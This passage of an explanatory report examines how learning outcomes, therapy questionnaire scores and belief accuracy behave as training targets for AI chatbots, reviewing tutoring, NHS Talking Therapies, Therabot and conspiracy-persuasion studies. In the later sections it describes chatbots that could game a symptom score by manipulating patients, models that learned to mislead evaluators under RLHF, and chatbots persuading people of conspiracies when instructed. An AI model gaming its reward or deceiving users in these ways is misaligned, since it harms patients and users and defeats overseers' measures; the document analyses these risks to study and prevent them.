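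The same risk exists for adults learning at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers carried out the study. The difference was 0.74 SD. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

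The gap was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. That group also reported learning more, so the participants' ratings matched the direction of the test results, unlike the Turkish students' ratings.

Scores also varied with how people used the chatbot. Those who let it write or repair most of their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the chatbot. The conceptual questions may have come from more careful programmers, who would have scored well anyway.

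The study also shows that it can be difficult to keep participants from using AI during a test. In the first pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A company that tests its users online would face the same problem, and its scores for unassisted performance could gradually come to reflect who cheats.

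### Giving up sooner

Help can also affect whether people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension for 10 to 15 minutes, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

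In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. But part of this gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by asking for answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an initial test without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, but was still statistically significant. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% for people who had used AI and 89% for those who had not.

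The evidence on persistence is less consistent. People who had used AI skipped more problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%). In the second experiment the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pay did not depend on correct answers in the fraction experiments, so a student with an exam at stake might persist longer.

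In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This seems to support tutors that give hints, but some of the difference between types of user probably reflects the people themselves. The few who had access to AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, while the control group, which also worked without AI, solved only 77%. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, but those problems may not have revealed differences in determination. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as proof that hints protect learning.

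### Other results from schools

Some trials have found benefits from AI help. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) prompted GPT-4 to act as an interactive homework tutor for high school students learning English, and reported gains in engagement and learning. Chung and colleagues also cite a review of 51 experiments in which ChatGPT improved learning on average, though the results varied widely. Of the 44 studies in that review that measured learning performance, only 13 lasted longer than eight weeks.

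Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tested whether an improvement with simulated students would carry over to real ones. Their system chose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a chatbot. It learned from a language model's score for each conversation, based on 14 features such as whether the student showed understanding. With simulated students, the system averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutoring company's usual instructions. In a live test with 359 Dutch high school students, the advantage disappeared: the system scored 0.565 and the usual instructions 0.569. The comparison isn't exact, because the live version had much less training in simulation. The researchers also found no significant improvement in whether students went on to do exercises the same day. They did not give a separate exam without AI.

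### When the test comes

Most of these tests came straight after practice, so they cannot show whether the differences lasted.

| Trial | Comparison | Result without AI | Time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei Python course | Adaptive or fixed problem order, both with a chatbot | 0.15 SD higher with adaptive order | 1 to 12 days after the last homework deadline |
| Turkish mathematics classes | GPT Base or no AI | 17% lower with GPT Base | After each practice session |
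| Turkish mathematics classes | GPT Tutor or no AI | No difference | After each practice session |
| Programmers learning Trio | Chatbot or no AI | 50% with a chatbot, 67% without | Straight after the tasks |
| Fractions, second experiment | Chatbot or no AI | 71% with a chatbot, 77% without | Straight after practice |

The Taipei exam came soon after the final module but more than ten weeks after the homework deadline for the first three modules, so students had to remember the early material, although later modules gave them more practice with it. No later exam tested what they still knew after the summer.

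*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial in which more than 6,000 middle school students took a test scheduled for one week after they practiced mathematics. The test covered both practiced and unpracticed material, so it could measure both retention and transfer. During practice, students with AI attempted fewer questions than students using the same software without it, but answered the ones they attempted more accurately. Practice data can't replace such a test, because a developer could call the AI version better or worse depending on which of these measures it used.

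### One exam score after five months

The Taipei exam was a good check because it measured unassisted skill and came too late for the algorithm to exploit. The same delay would make it a very slow training signal. Baldo and colleagues trained their counseling model for 200 steps. If each step had to wait for a five-month course and an exam, training would take 83 years.

Credit assignment would also be hard, because each student had a single mark covering about 150 problems. Even the comparison between the two groups was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Testing ten versions of the algorithm in groups of the same size would require about 3,850 students.

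Faster signals provide more data but track learning less closely. Chung and colleagues found that the number of serious attempts explained only 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the number of all submissions. A developer who trained on serious attempts every day and kept the exam for evaluation might not discover until the end of the course that the algorithm had begun to raise the count without improving learning.

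## Therapy outcome scores as targets

Some therapy patients report their symptoms every week, whereas the Taipei students took one exam after five months. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public program of psychological treatment for depression and anxiety, asks patients to fill in questionnaires at every session. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026), 674,683 referrals completed a course of treatment that year, with an average of 8.6 sessions. If every session produced a set of scores, there would be about 5.8 million sets a year, which is frequent enough feedback to train on.

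The program, known until 2023 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), also has national targets for these scores, so it gives some idea of what happens to a self-report scale when people have a reason to improve the scores.

### Two questionnaires and three outcomes

The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep. Patients rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety and is scored the same way, with a maximum of 21.

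NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), updated in 2024, counts a patient as a clinical case at 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. A reliable change is at least six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7. For some conditions, such as social anxiety, services replace the GAD-7 with a more specific questionnaire. The program reports three outcomes, shown here with results from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026).

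| Outcome | Rule | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The patient starts as a clinical case and ends below both cut-offs | 51.2% |
| Reliable improvement | At least one score falls by a reliable amount and neither rises by one | 68.7% |
| Reliable recovery | The patient meets both rules | 48.4% |

The recovery rate for the whole year was 50.1%. This rate excludes patients who started below both cut-offs, since they could not meet the definition of recovery, and counts patients with no final score as not recovered.

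A reliable change has to exceed the questionnaire's measurement error. Jacobson and Truax proposed the usual formula in 1991:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − *r*)).

SD is the spread of scores among patients, and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, or how closely two measurements agree when nothing has changed. With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, for example, the result is 5.5, so a patient's score would have to fall by at least six points. Measurement error alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

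### From 10 to 9, and from 24 to 12

The choice of outcome decides which patients count as successes. Consider three patients on the depression score alone.

| PHQ-9 at start and end | Fall | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 1 point | Yes | No | No |
| 24 to 12 | 12 points | No | Yes | No |
| 15 to 9 | 6 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When recovery means a depression score below 10, a patient who goes from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, even though they may only have had a slightly better two weeks. A patient whose severe symptoms halve, from 24 to 12, does not. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery* makes the same point about patients who start just above the cutoff. A service that has to raise its recovery rate does better by treating people with mild depression.

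For years, the main target was a recovery rate of at least 50%, which the program first reached in January 2017. Since April 2024, the national standards for outcomes have used reliable recovery and reliable improvement instead. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* sets the target for reliable recovery at 51% in 2026/27, rising to 53% in 2028/29, and the target for reliable improvement at 69%, rising to 71%. The patient who goes from 10 to 9 no longer helps a service meet either target, while the patient who goes from 24 to 12 counts toward reliable improvement.

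In the March 2026 figures, 26,713 of the 28,245 patients who recovered did so reliably, so about 5% recovered without a reliable improvement. A much larger group, at least 10,398 patients, started as clinical cases and improved reliably but were still above a cut-off at the end, so the recovery target gave services no credit for them.

The newer targets also have gaps. Reliable recovery requires a six-point fall for someone who starts at 15 but a 15-point fall for someone who starts at 24, so it still favors moderate cases. Reliable improvement can hide a decline. If a patient's anxiety score falls from 14 to 10 while their depression score rises from 12 to 17, the patient counts as reliably improved, because a five-point rise on the PHQ-9 is too small to count as reliable change. Using both targets makes it harder for a service to gain from any one of these gaps.

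### Stopping at the right moment

NHS England's manual lists practices that can improve the figures without helping patients. Services could concentrate on less severe cases. Because a course of treatment requires only two sessions, they could also put people through a single workshop after their assessment and count them as having completed treatment. Or they could discharge patients as soon as their scores reach the recovery threshold, before the patients have learned enough to stay well.

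Discharging patients at their first low score would raise the recovery rate even if therapy did nothing. Suppose a patient's depression stays at 11, and measurement error moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of scoring 9 or less is about 23% at any one session. Over eight sessions, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such score is about 87%. A service that stops at the first low score would therefore record many more recoveries than one that fixes the final session in advance. Reliable recovery for a patient who started at 11 requires a score of 5 or less, and the chance of reaching that by luck within eight sessions is about 2%.

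It is harder to establish how often services do such things. *Incentives in Healthcare Systems* examines a payment-by-results system under which outcomes have affected services' income. *Slaves to the machine*, published by BACP, a professional body for counselors, describes an anonymous counselor who had worked for ten years with ethnic minority patients, most of them refugees and asylum seekers. Managers stopped the work because these patients' recovery rates were lowering the service's figures. This is one person's account, but the incentive is real. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme* (Moller, Ryans and colleagues, 2019) reports a recovery rate of 58.1% in the least deprived areas of England and 41.0% in the most deprived, so a service could raise its average by treating fewer people from deprived areas.

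There are also allegations of direct pressure on therapists. In a conference talk reported by The Independent (Dalton, 2021), Elizabeth Cotton of Cardiff Metropolitan University said that 41% of the program's therapists had been asked to manipulate data on patients' progress. NHS officials replied that patients give their views when therapists are not present. That is the rule for questionnaires about patients' experience of the service, which NHS England's *Service standards* says patients should never complete in front of the clinician. For the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the manual recommends that patients fill them in online before a session but allows them to do so during one, and the therapist sees the scores either way.

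### What open outcome data made possible

The strongest case for the program is that it collects almost everyone's scores and publishes the results. Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, cite a survey from before the program in which only 38% of patients had scores from both the beginning and end of therapy. IAPT raised that to 98% by collecting scores at every session, so patients who leave early still have a recent score. Patients with missing scores tended to have done worse, so leaving them out had made services look more effective than they were.

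Clark and colleagues used the public data to compare 211 local services. In 2014–15, the share of patients who reliably recovered ranged from 17.6% to 64.6% across services. Services did better when patients started treatment sooner, missed fewer appointments and had more sessions, and when the services treated more of the people referred to them and recorded each patient's problem. Services that improved on these features the following year tended to improve their outcomes as well. Together with local deprivation, the features accounted for 33% of the variation between services in how much reliable improvement changed.

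This is useful knowledge that no single clinic could have produced. But the study was observational and relied entirely on patients' own reports. Patients who attend more sessions also fill in the same questionnaire more often, which could lower their scores even if the extra sessions don't help. Clark has a stake in the result as the program's national adviser, but the data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

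### Who gets counted, and who does the judging

Michael Scott, a Liverpool psychologist, has been one of the program's most persistent critics. In *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)* (2018), he reports interviewing 90 of the program's clients, whom he met as an expert witness in personal injury cases. He used a structured diagnostic interview, in which the assessor asks about every symptom of a disorder and judges whether each is severe enough to count. By that standard, only 9.2% had recovered.

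The people in the sample were making injury claims, many had post-traumatic stress, and the median number of treatment sessions was four, so their results can't show how the average patient fares. Losing a diagnosis is also a different requirement from scoring below a cut-off. But some individual cases support Scott's objection to relying on questionnaires. One woman with a phobia of car travel left treatment when her phobia score had fallen to 0. She no longer avoided cars, but she was still highly anxious in them and still met the criteria for a phobia.

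In a second article, *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme does what it says …* (2020), Scott objected that the program has no independent assessment and no comparison group. He cited a 2006 study of more than 11,000 clients of earlier counseling services, in which five or six out of ten recovered on a different questionnaire. If that comparison is fair, the program did not improve on the earlier services. Clark's point about missing scores partly answers this, since incomplete data may have inflated the older services' recovery rates, but it does not make up for the lack of a comparison group.

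Scott also objects that the published rates cover only people who attended at least two sessions. NHS England (2026) reports that 160,175 referrals ended in June 2026, of which 58,029 had finished a course of treatment and 26,698 had reliably recovered. The official reliable recovery rate was 48.1%, but only about 17% of all the referrals that ended had reliably recovered. The 17% figure understates how well the therapy works, because many of the others never came to an appointment or needed a different service. The official rate is too generous, because it leaves out patients who found the first session useless and never returned.

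Some groups of patients are also more likely to drop out. In *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies in Norfolk and Waveney* by Burke, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), younger people and those in deprived areas were less likely both to complete treatment and to recover.

### Scores that fall without treatment

Even honest scores from every patient would not show how much therapy helped, because depression scores tend to fall after someone asks for help. One reason is regression to the mean. People seek treatment when they feel worse than usual, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one. In the simplest case,

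expected later score = *m* + *r* × (first score − *m*),

where *m* is the average for people like the patient and *r* is the correlation between scores at the two times. If *m* is 10 and *r* is 0.6, someone who arrives with a score of 18 should be at 14.8 later on, a fall of 3.2 points with no treatment at all. The reliable-change rule does not remove this effect. It allows for errors in the questionnaire, but a bad month that passes on its own is a real change, and the therapist still had nothing to do with it.

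Scores can also fall because people answer the same questions repeatedly, an objection Scott raises to weekly testing. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues demonstrated a related effect in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (2018). In several field studies, they randomly varied when people began a series of surveys. People answering for the first time reported more negative moods and symptoms than people who had answered before, at the same point in time. Recovery could not explain the difference, since start times were assigned at random.

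Third, patients may come to read the scale differently. On the PHQ-9, they rate how often each symptom has "bothered" them. A patient who sleeps as badly as before may choose a lower number because they have learned not to dread it, which is arguably a benefit. Another may choose a lower number because they have decided that everyone sleeps badly and that their earlier answer was an exaggeration. The total falls by the same amount in both cases. Fried and colleagues (2016) tested four common depression scales and found that the scores did not measure quite the same thing before and after treatment, which makes the change in score hard to interpret.

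Finally, patients may want to please a therapist who has been kind to them, or to avoid seeming ungrateful. These effects can all occur without anyone cheating, and in a service without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the average fall in scores they explain.

### The Therabot trial

A randomized trial can measure how much symptom scores would have fallen without the treatment. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The 210 participants were American adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to four weeks of treatment with Therabot and 104 to a waitlist that got the chatbot only after the study ended. The table gives the average fall in symptom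 scores since the start.

| Participants with | Therabot, week 4 | Waitlist, week 4 | Therabot, week 8 | Waitlist, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

Each row uses a different questionnaire, with the PHQ-9 used for depression. Heinz and colleagues reported a large effect on depression, 0.85 to 0.90 SD, and somewhat smaller effects in the other two groups. Participants spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

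By week 8, people with depression who had used Therabot had improved by 7.9 points, more than the six that the NHS counts as reliable. People on the waitlist had improved by 4.2 points, over half as much. A company that published only its own users' scores could have credited its chatbot with all 7.9 points.

Comparing a therapy with a waitlist may make the therapy look better than it is, because people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. Furukawa and colleagues (2014) compared control groups across many trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waitlists did worse than people who received no treatment. A waitlist also doesn't control for the attention, daily routine and expectation of getting better that come with any new app.

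An active control gives the comparison group something to do as well. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to either Woebot, an earlier, scripted chatbot, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen further in the Woebot group, but GAD-7 scores had fallen in both groups, with no clear difference between them. Without the e-book group, Woebot would have seemed to relieve anxiety too.

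He, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a stronger control. They assigned 148 Chinese students with depressive symptoms to a therapy chatbot called XiaoE, an e-book or a general-purpose chatbot for one week. Depression was 0.51 SD lower with XiaoE at the end of the week and 0.31 SD lower a month later. Because one control group also used a chatbot, the benefit is less likely to have come simply from having something to talk to, though a week is a very short course of therapy.

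In a trial by Spytska (2025) of 104 women in Ukraine with anxiety disorders, anxiety scores fell by 45% to 50% with a human therapist and by 30% to 35% with a chatbot called Friend. The trial had no untreated group, so some of both reductions may have been regression to the mean.

The Therabot follow-up ended only four weeks after the main treatment period, too soon to show whether improvements lasted long-term. Ali, Rhodes and colleagues (2017) followed 439 patients who had recovered after brief cognitive behavioral treatment in IAPT services and were counted as successes in the official figures. Within a year, 53% had relapsed, most of them in the first six months.

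### Training on patients' own outcomes

Therabot's developers fine-tuned language models on therapy conversations written by experts rather than on its patients' scores. The models learned to imitate what experts thought a good therapist would say. The counseling model of Baldo and colleagues learned from psychologists' preferences between replies. In both cases, the training target was a professional's opinion of the conversation. The PHQ-9 was a held-out measure in the Therabot trial, which makes the result easier to believe, since nothing in training had pushed the chatbot toward lowering that score.

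A system for chronic pain came closer to training on outcomes. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) offered 278 American veterans ten weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone. One group had a standard 45-minute call every week. For the other group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose each week among a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call and an automated message. The algorithm learned from patients' daily reports, including their step counts and how much pain had interfered with their activities.

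At three months, the two groups did about equally well on a separate questionnaire about disability, although the algorithm had used less than half as much therapist time. At six months, 37% of its patients had improved by a meaningful amount, compared with 19% of the other group. Because the final questionnaire was not the algorithm's reward, the trial included the kind of check that the NHS targets lack. But the algorithm could choose among only three actions, and human therapists did the talking, so it could not flatter patients or change how they thought about the questions.

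A chatbot trained to lower PHQ-9 scores would have far more freedom. It could learn to cheer people up just before the questionnaire, or to suggest that they needn't count a symptom they have had for years. It could express disappointment at high scores, which would lead some patients to report lower ones. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that it might use such tactics only on the patients they work on. None of these tactics would show up as an error in the data, and any fall of six points would satisfy a reliable-change rule, however the chatbot had produced it.

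Comparison with a waitlist group would not reveal the problem either. It shows how far scores fall without the chatbot, but scores would fall further with either an effective therapist or a chatbot that had taught patients to give lower answers. To tell these apart, a developer would need a measure that the chatbot cannot talk the patient into changing, such as a diagnostic interview by someone who does not know which treatment the patient had. Scott's demand for independent assessment would matter much more for a trained chatbot than for the NHS. Interviews are expensive, but interviewing a random sample of patients a few months after treatment would be enough for a check.

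### Giving the scores to therapists

Scores can improve treatment without becoming a target. In the 1990s, the psychologist Michael Lambert began studying the effects of giving therapists regular reports on their patients' progress. His system compares each patient's scores with the usual course of recovery for people who started with similar scores, and warns the therapist when a patient is "not on track". Therapists need the warning because they often fail to notice that a patient is getting worse.

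Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010) combined six trials with more than 6,000 patients. Among patients who were not on track, feedback improved outcomes by 0.28 SD when the analysis included everyone assigned to it, and by 0.53 SD when it included only those whose therapists received the reports. Lambert had helped create both the questionnaire and the feedback system. Later estimates by other researchers are smaller. A Cochrane review by Kendrick and colleagues (2016) covered 17 trials and found no clear overall improvement in symptoms. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021) combined 58 studies and found an average benefit of 0.15 SD and slightly fewer dropouts.

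The most relevant trial took place in IAPT. Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients, either to work as usual or to receive warnings based on PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Patients who were not on track ended treatment with depression scores 0.23 SD lower if their therapist had received the warnings. The effect is small, but the patients were already filling in the questionnaires, so the extra cost was low.

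A score used as feedback only has to help the therapist decide what to examine. The NHS manual gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress who reports fewer intrusive memories. The therapist should check whether the patient is also avoiding more reminders of the trauma, because avoidance can make the memories less frequent without treating the condition. If so, the next sessions should deal with the avoidance. An algorithm rewarded for the total score would not be rewarded for making this check, and might learn to encourage avoidance because it can improve the score.

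In England, the same questionnaires guide treatment and determine whether a service meets its targets, so a therapist who reports that a low score is misleading may make the service look worse. The NHS could keep the weekly scores for treatment and judge services by independent interviews with a random sample of former patients, so that therapists would have less to lose by recording an accurate high score.

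## Belief accuracy as a target

A developer could try to train a chatbot on how accurate its users' beliefs become. Beliefs about the world are easier to check than answers to the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Nobody can look up whether a patient who reports feeling less low is correct, but a claim such as "this medicine is safe to take with alcohol" is true or false whatever the user feels about it.

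### Scoring a belief

A yes-or-no question treats someone who is 55% sure of a claim the same as someone who is 99% sure. Asking for a probability preserves the difference, and the Brier score turns the answer into a measure of error:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Here *p* is the probability the person assigns to the claim, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. Suppose a conversation raises a user's probability for a claim from 0.7 to 0.9. The user's score improves from 0.09 to 0.01 if the claim is true and worsens from 0.49 to 0.81 if it is false. The possible loss is four times the possible gain, so a chatbot that does this for many claims improves its users' average score only if more than 80% of those claims are true.

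The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people can expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes a claim with probability *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second term is zero only for an honest report. A person who is 70% sure should expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. Scoring people by the plain distance between *p* and *o* would encourage them to exaggerate, because the same person should expect an error of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

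Another common measure is calibration. A person is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true. Calibration alone is a poor target because, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, a constant guess at the base rate has no calibration error. If half the claims in a set are true, a user who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, and has a Brier score of 0.25. A user who gives 90% to every true claim and 10% to every false one is slightly too cautious, but scores 0.01.

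### Rewarding a model for its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues trained a model on the accuracy of forecasts made from its text (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024). They call a model linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The model therefore has to express its uncertainty in a way that readers can use.

The team started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and a collection of trivia questions. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a larger model merged them into one, adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give roughly those probabilities. The team trained Llama to write paragraphs like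 the merged ones before reinforcement learning.

In the reinforcement learning step, Llama wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to the trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is another proper scoring rule. A probability of 0.9 gave a reward of −0.11, and 0.5 gave −0.69. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the rule penalizes text especially heavily when it makes readers confident of a wrong answer.

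The simulated reader was originally a large language model. To make training more efficient, the team replaced it with two smaller models trained on its forecasts. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. The team also penalized Llama for moving too far from its starting point, which limited how much it could exploit the smaller models' mistakes.

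Human readers then made forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs, as a held-out check on the simulation. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those based on text from a model trained only for factual correctness, and significantly better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement also carried over to science questions and short biographies, which were not part of the training.

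Band and colleagues were interested in users who rely heavily on the model, so they told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew. Real users have mistaken beliefs and may distrust a chatbot that contradicts them. The readers also made their forecasts directly from the paragraph. The experiment therefore shows how well a text can inform someone who accepts it, but not what that person would know a week later.

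Several later projects apply proper scoring rules to a model's own answers instead. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a score for the model's stated confidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness improves both accuracy and calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the model trained on the Brier score did best on that score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. These methods can make a chatbot a better source of information, but they don't measure what its users come to believe.

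### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, measured what people believed. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explain why and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three-round conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

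Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and two months. Average belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. Even if the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in a set of other conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points, and was still 2.5 points lower two months later.

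*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that participant screening did not fully match the published description and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,094 people instead of 2,190. The accompanying summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

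Replications also support the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with the chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the original conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them.

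Lower belief improved accuracy in these studies because nearly all the theories were false. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's conversations as true and one as misleading. In the 1.2% of cases where participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, the conversation did not significantly reduce belief, but that group was too small to rule out a large change in either direction.

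### The same conversation with the truth reversed

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people only when it argues for the truth. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for it or against it. In the first study, which used a version without most of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against the theory. The sizes of these two effects were not significantly different statistically. For someone who starts at 55% on a false theory, an average conversation against the theory would improve their Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18, and an average conversation in favor would worsen the score to 0.47.

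The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes. In both studies, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. A developer who measured only how much users' beliefs changed and how much they liked the conversation could not tell which chatbot was making them less accurate.

In another study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall remained at 11.0. They also tested four newer models without this instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points.

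### Political knowledge and political persuasion

People also use chatbots to look up facts without asking for a debate. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated all the statements again.

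Research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones. The researchers estimated this effect at 0.26 and the additional effect of using a chatbot at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They conclude that chatbots informed people as well as search did. The estimate fits that conclusion, but the interval extends well beyond the ±0.05 they had defined as negligible, so a difference of up to half the effect of research itself remains possible.

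Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner on average. In follow-up experiments, telling GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no clear difference to what people learned. All these trials measured agreement on a seven-point scale, not probabilities, so their results can't be converted into Brier scores. They also tested people right after they finished their research.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion instead of knowledge, in three experiments covering 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced factual accuracy.

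A developer who rewarded changes in belief could therefore end up with a less truthful chatbot. Rewarding belief accuracy also encourages persuasion, since users' scores can't improve unless their beliefs change. But it rewards only changes toward the answer marked correct, so the answer key has to be right.

### Correct answers that fail to convince

Training on human approval can make false answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on human approval in question answering and programming, and evaluators became worse at spotting the models' errors.

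The researchers also tried rewarding only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure".

Rewarding a model for users' accuracy would discourage both failures, because users score badly if they believe a wrong answer or remain unsure about a right one. The 2026 conspiracy experiments don't repeat the earlier test, because they used newer models that were instructed to mislead rather than trained on approval. They still support the concern that test raised, since people often failed to notice when a chatbot was misleading them and sometimes preferred the misleading chatbot.

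### Who writes the answer key

Many questions that people ask chatbots do not come with answers, as trivia questions do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a language model with web access to check the theories participants had named. It classified 91% as false and 2% as true, leaving about 7% in between. A developer could exclude such uncertain cases, but the chatbot would then get no training on questions where users may most need help.

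An error in the answer key reverses the reward for that claim. Suppose the key marks a true claim as false, and the chatbot persuades a user to lower their probability for the claim from 0.7 to 0.1. The recorded Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.01, while the correct score worsens from 0.09 to 0.81. Further optimization would make the chatbot more effective at persuading users of the error.

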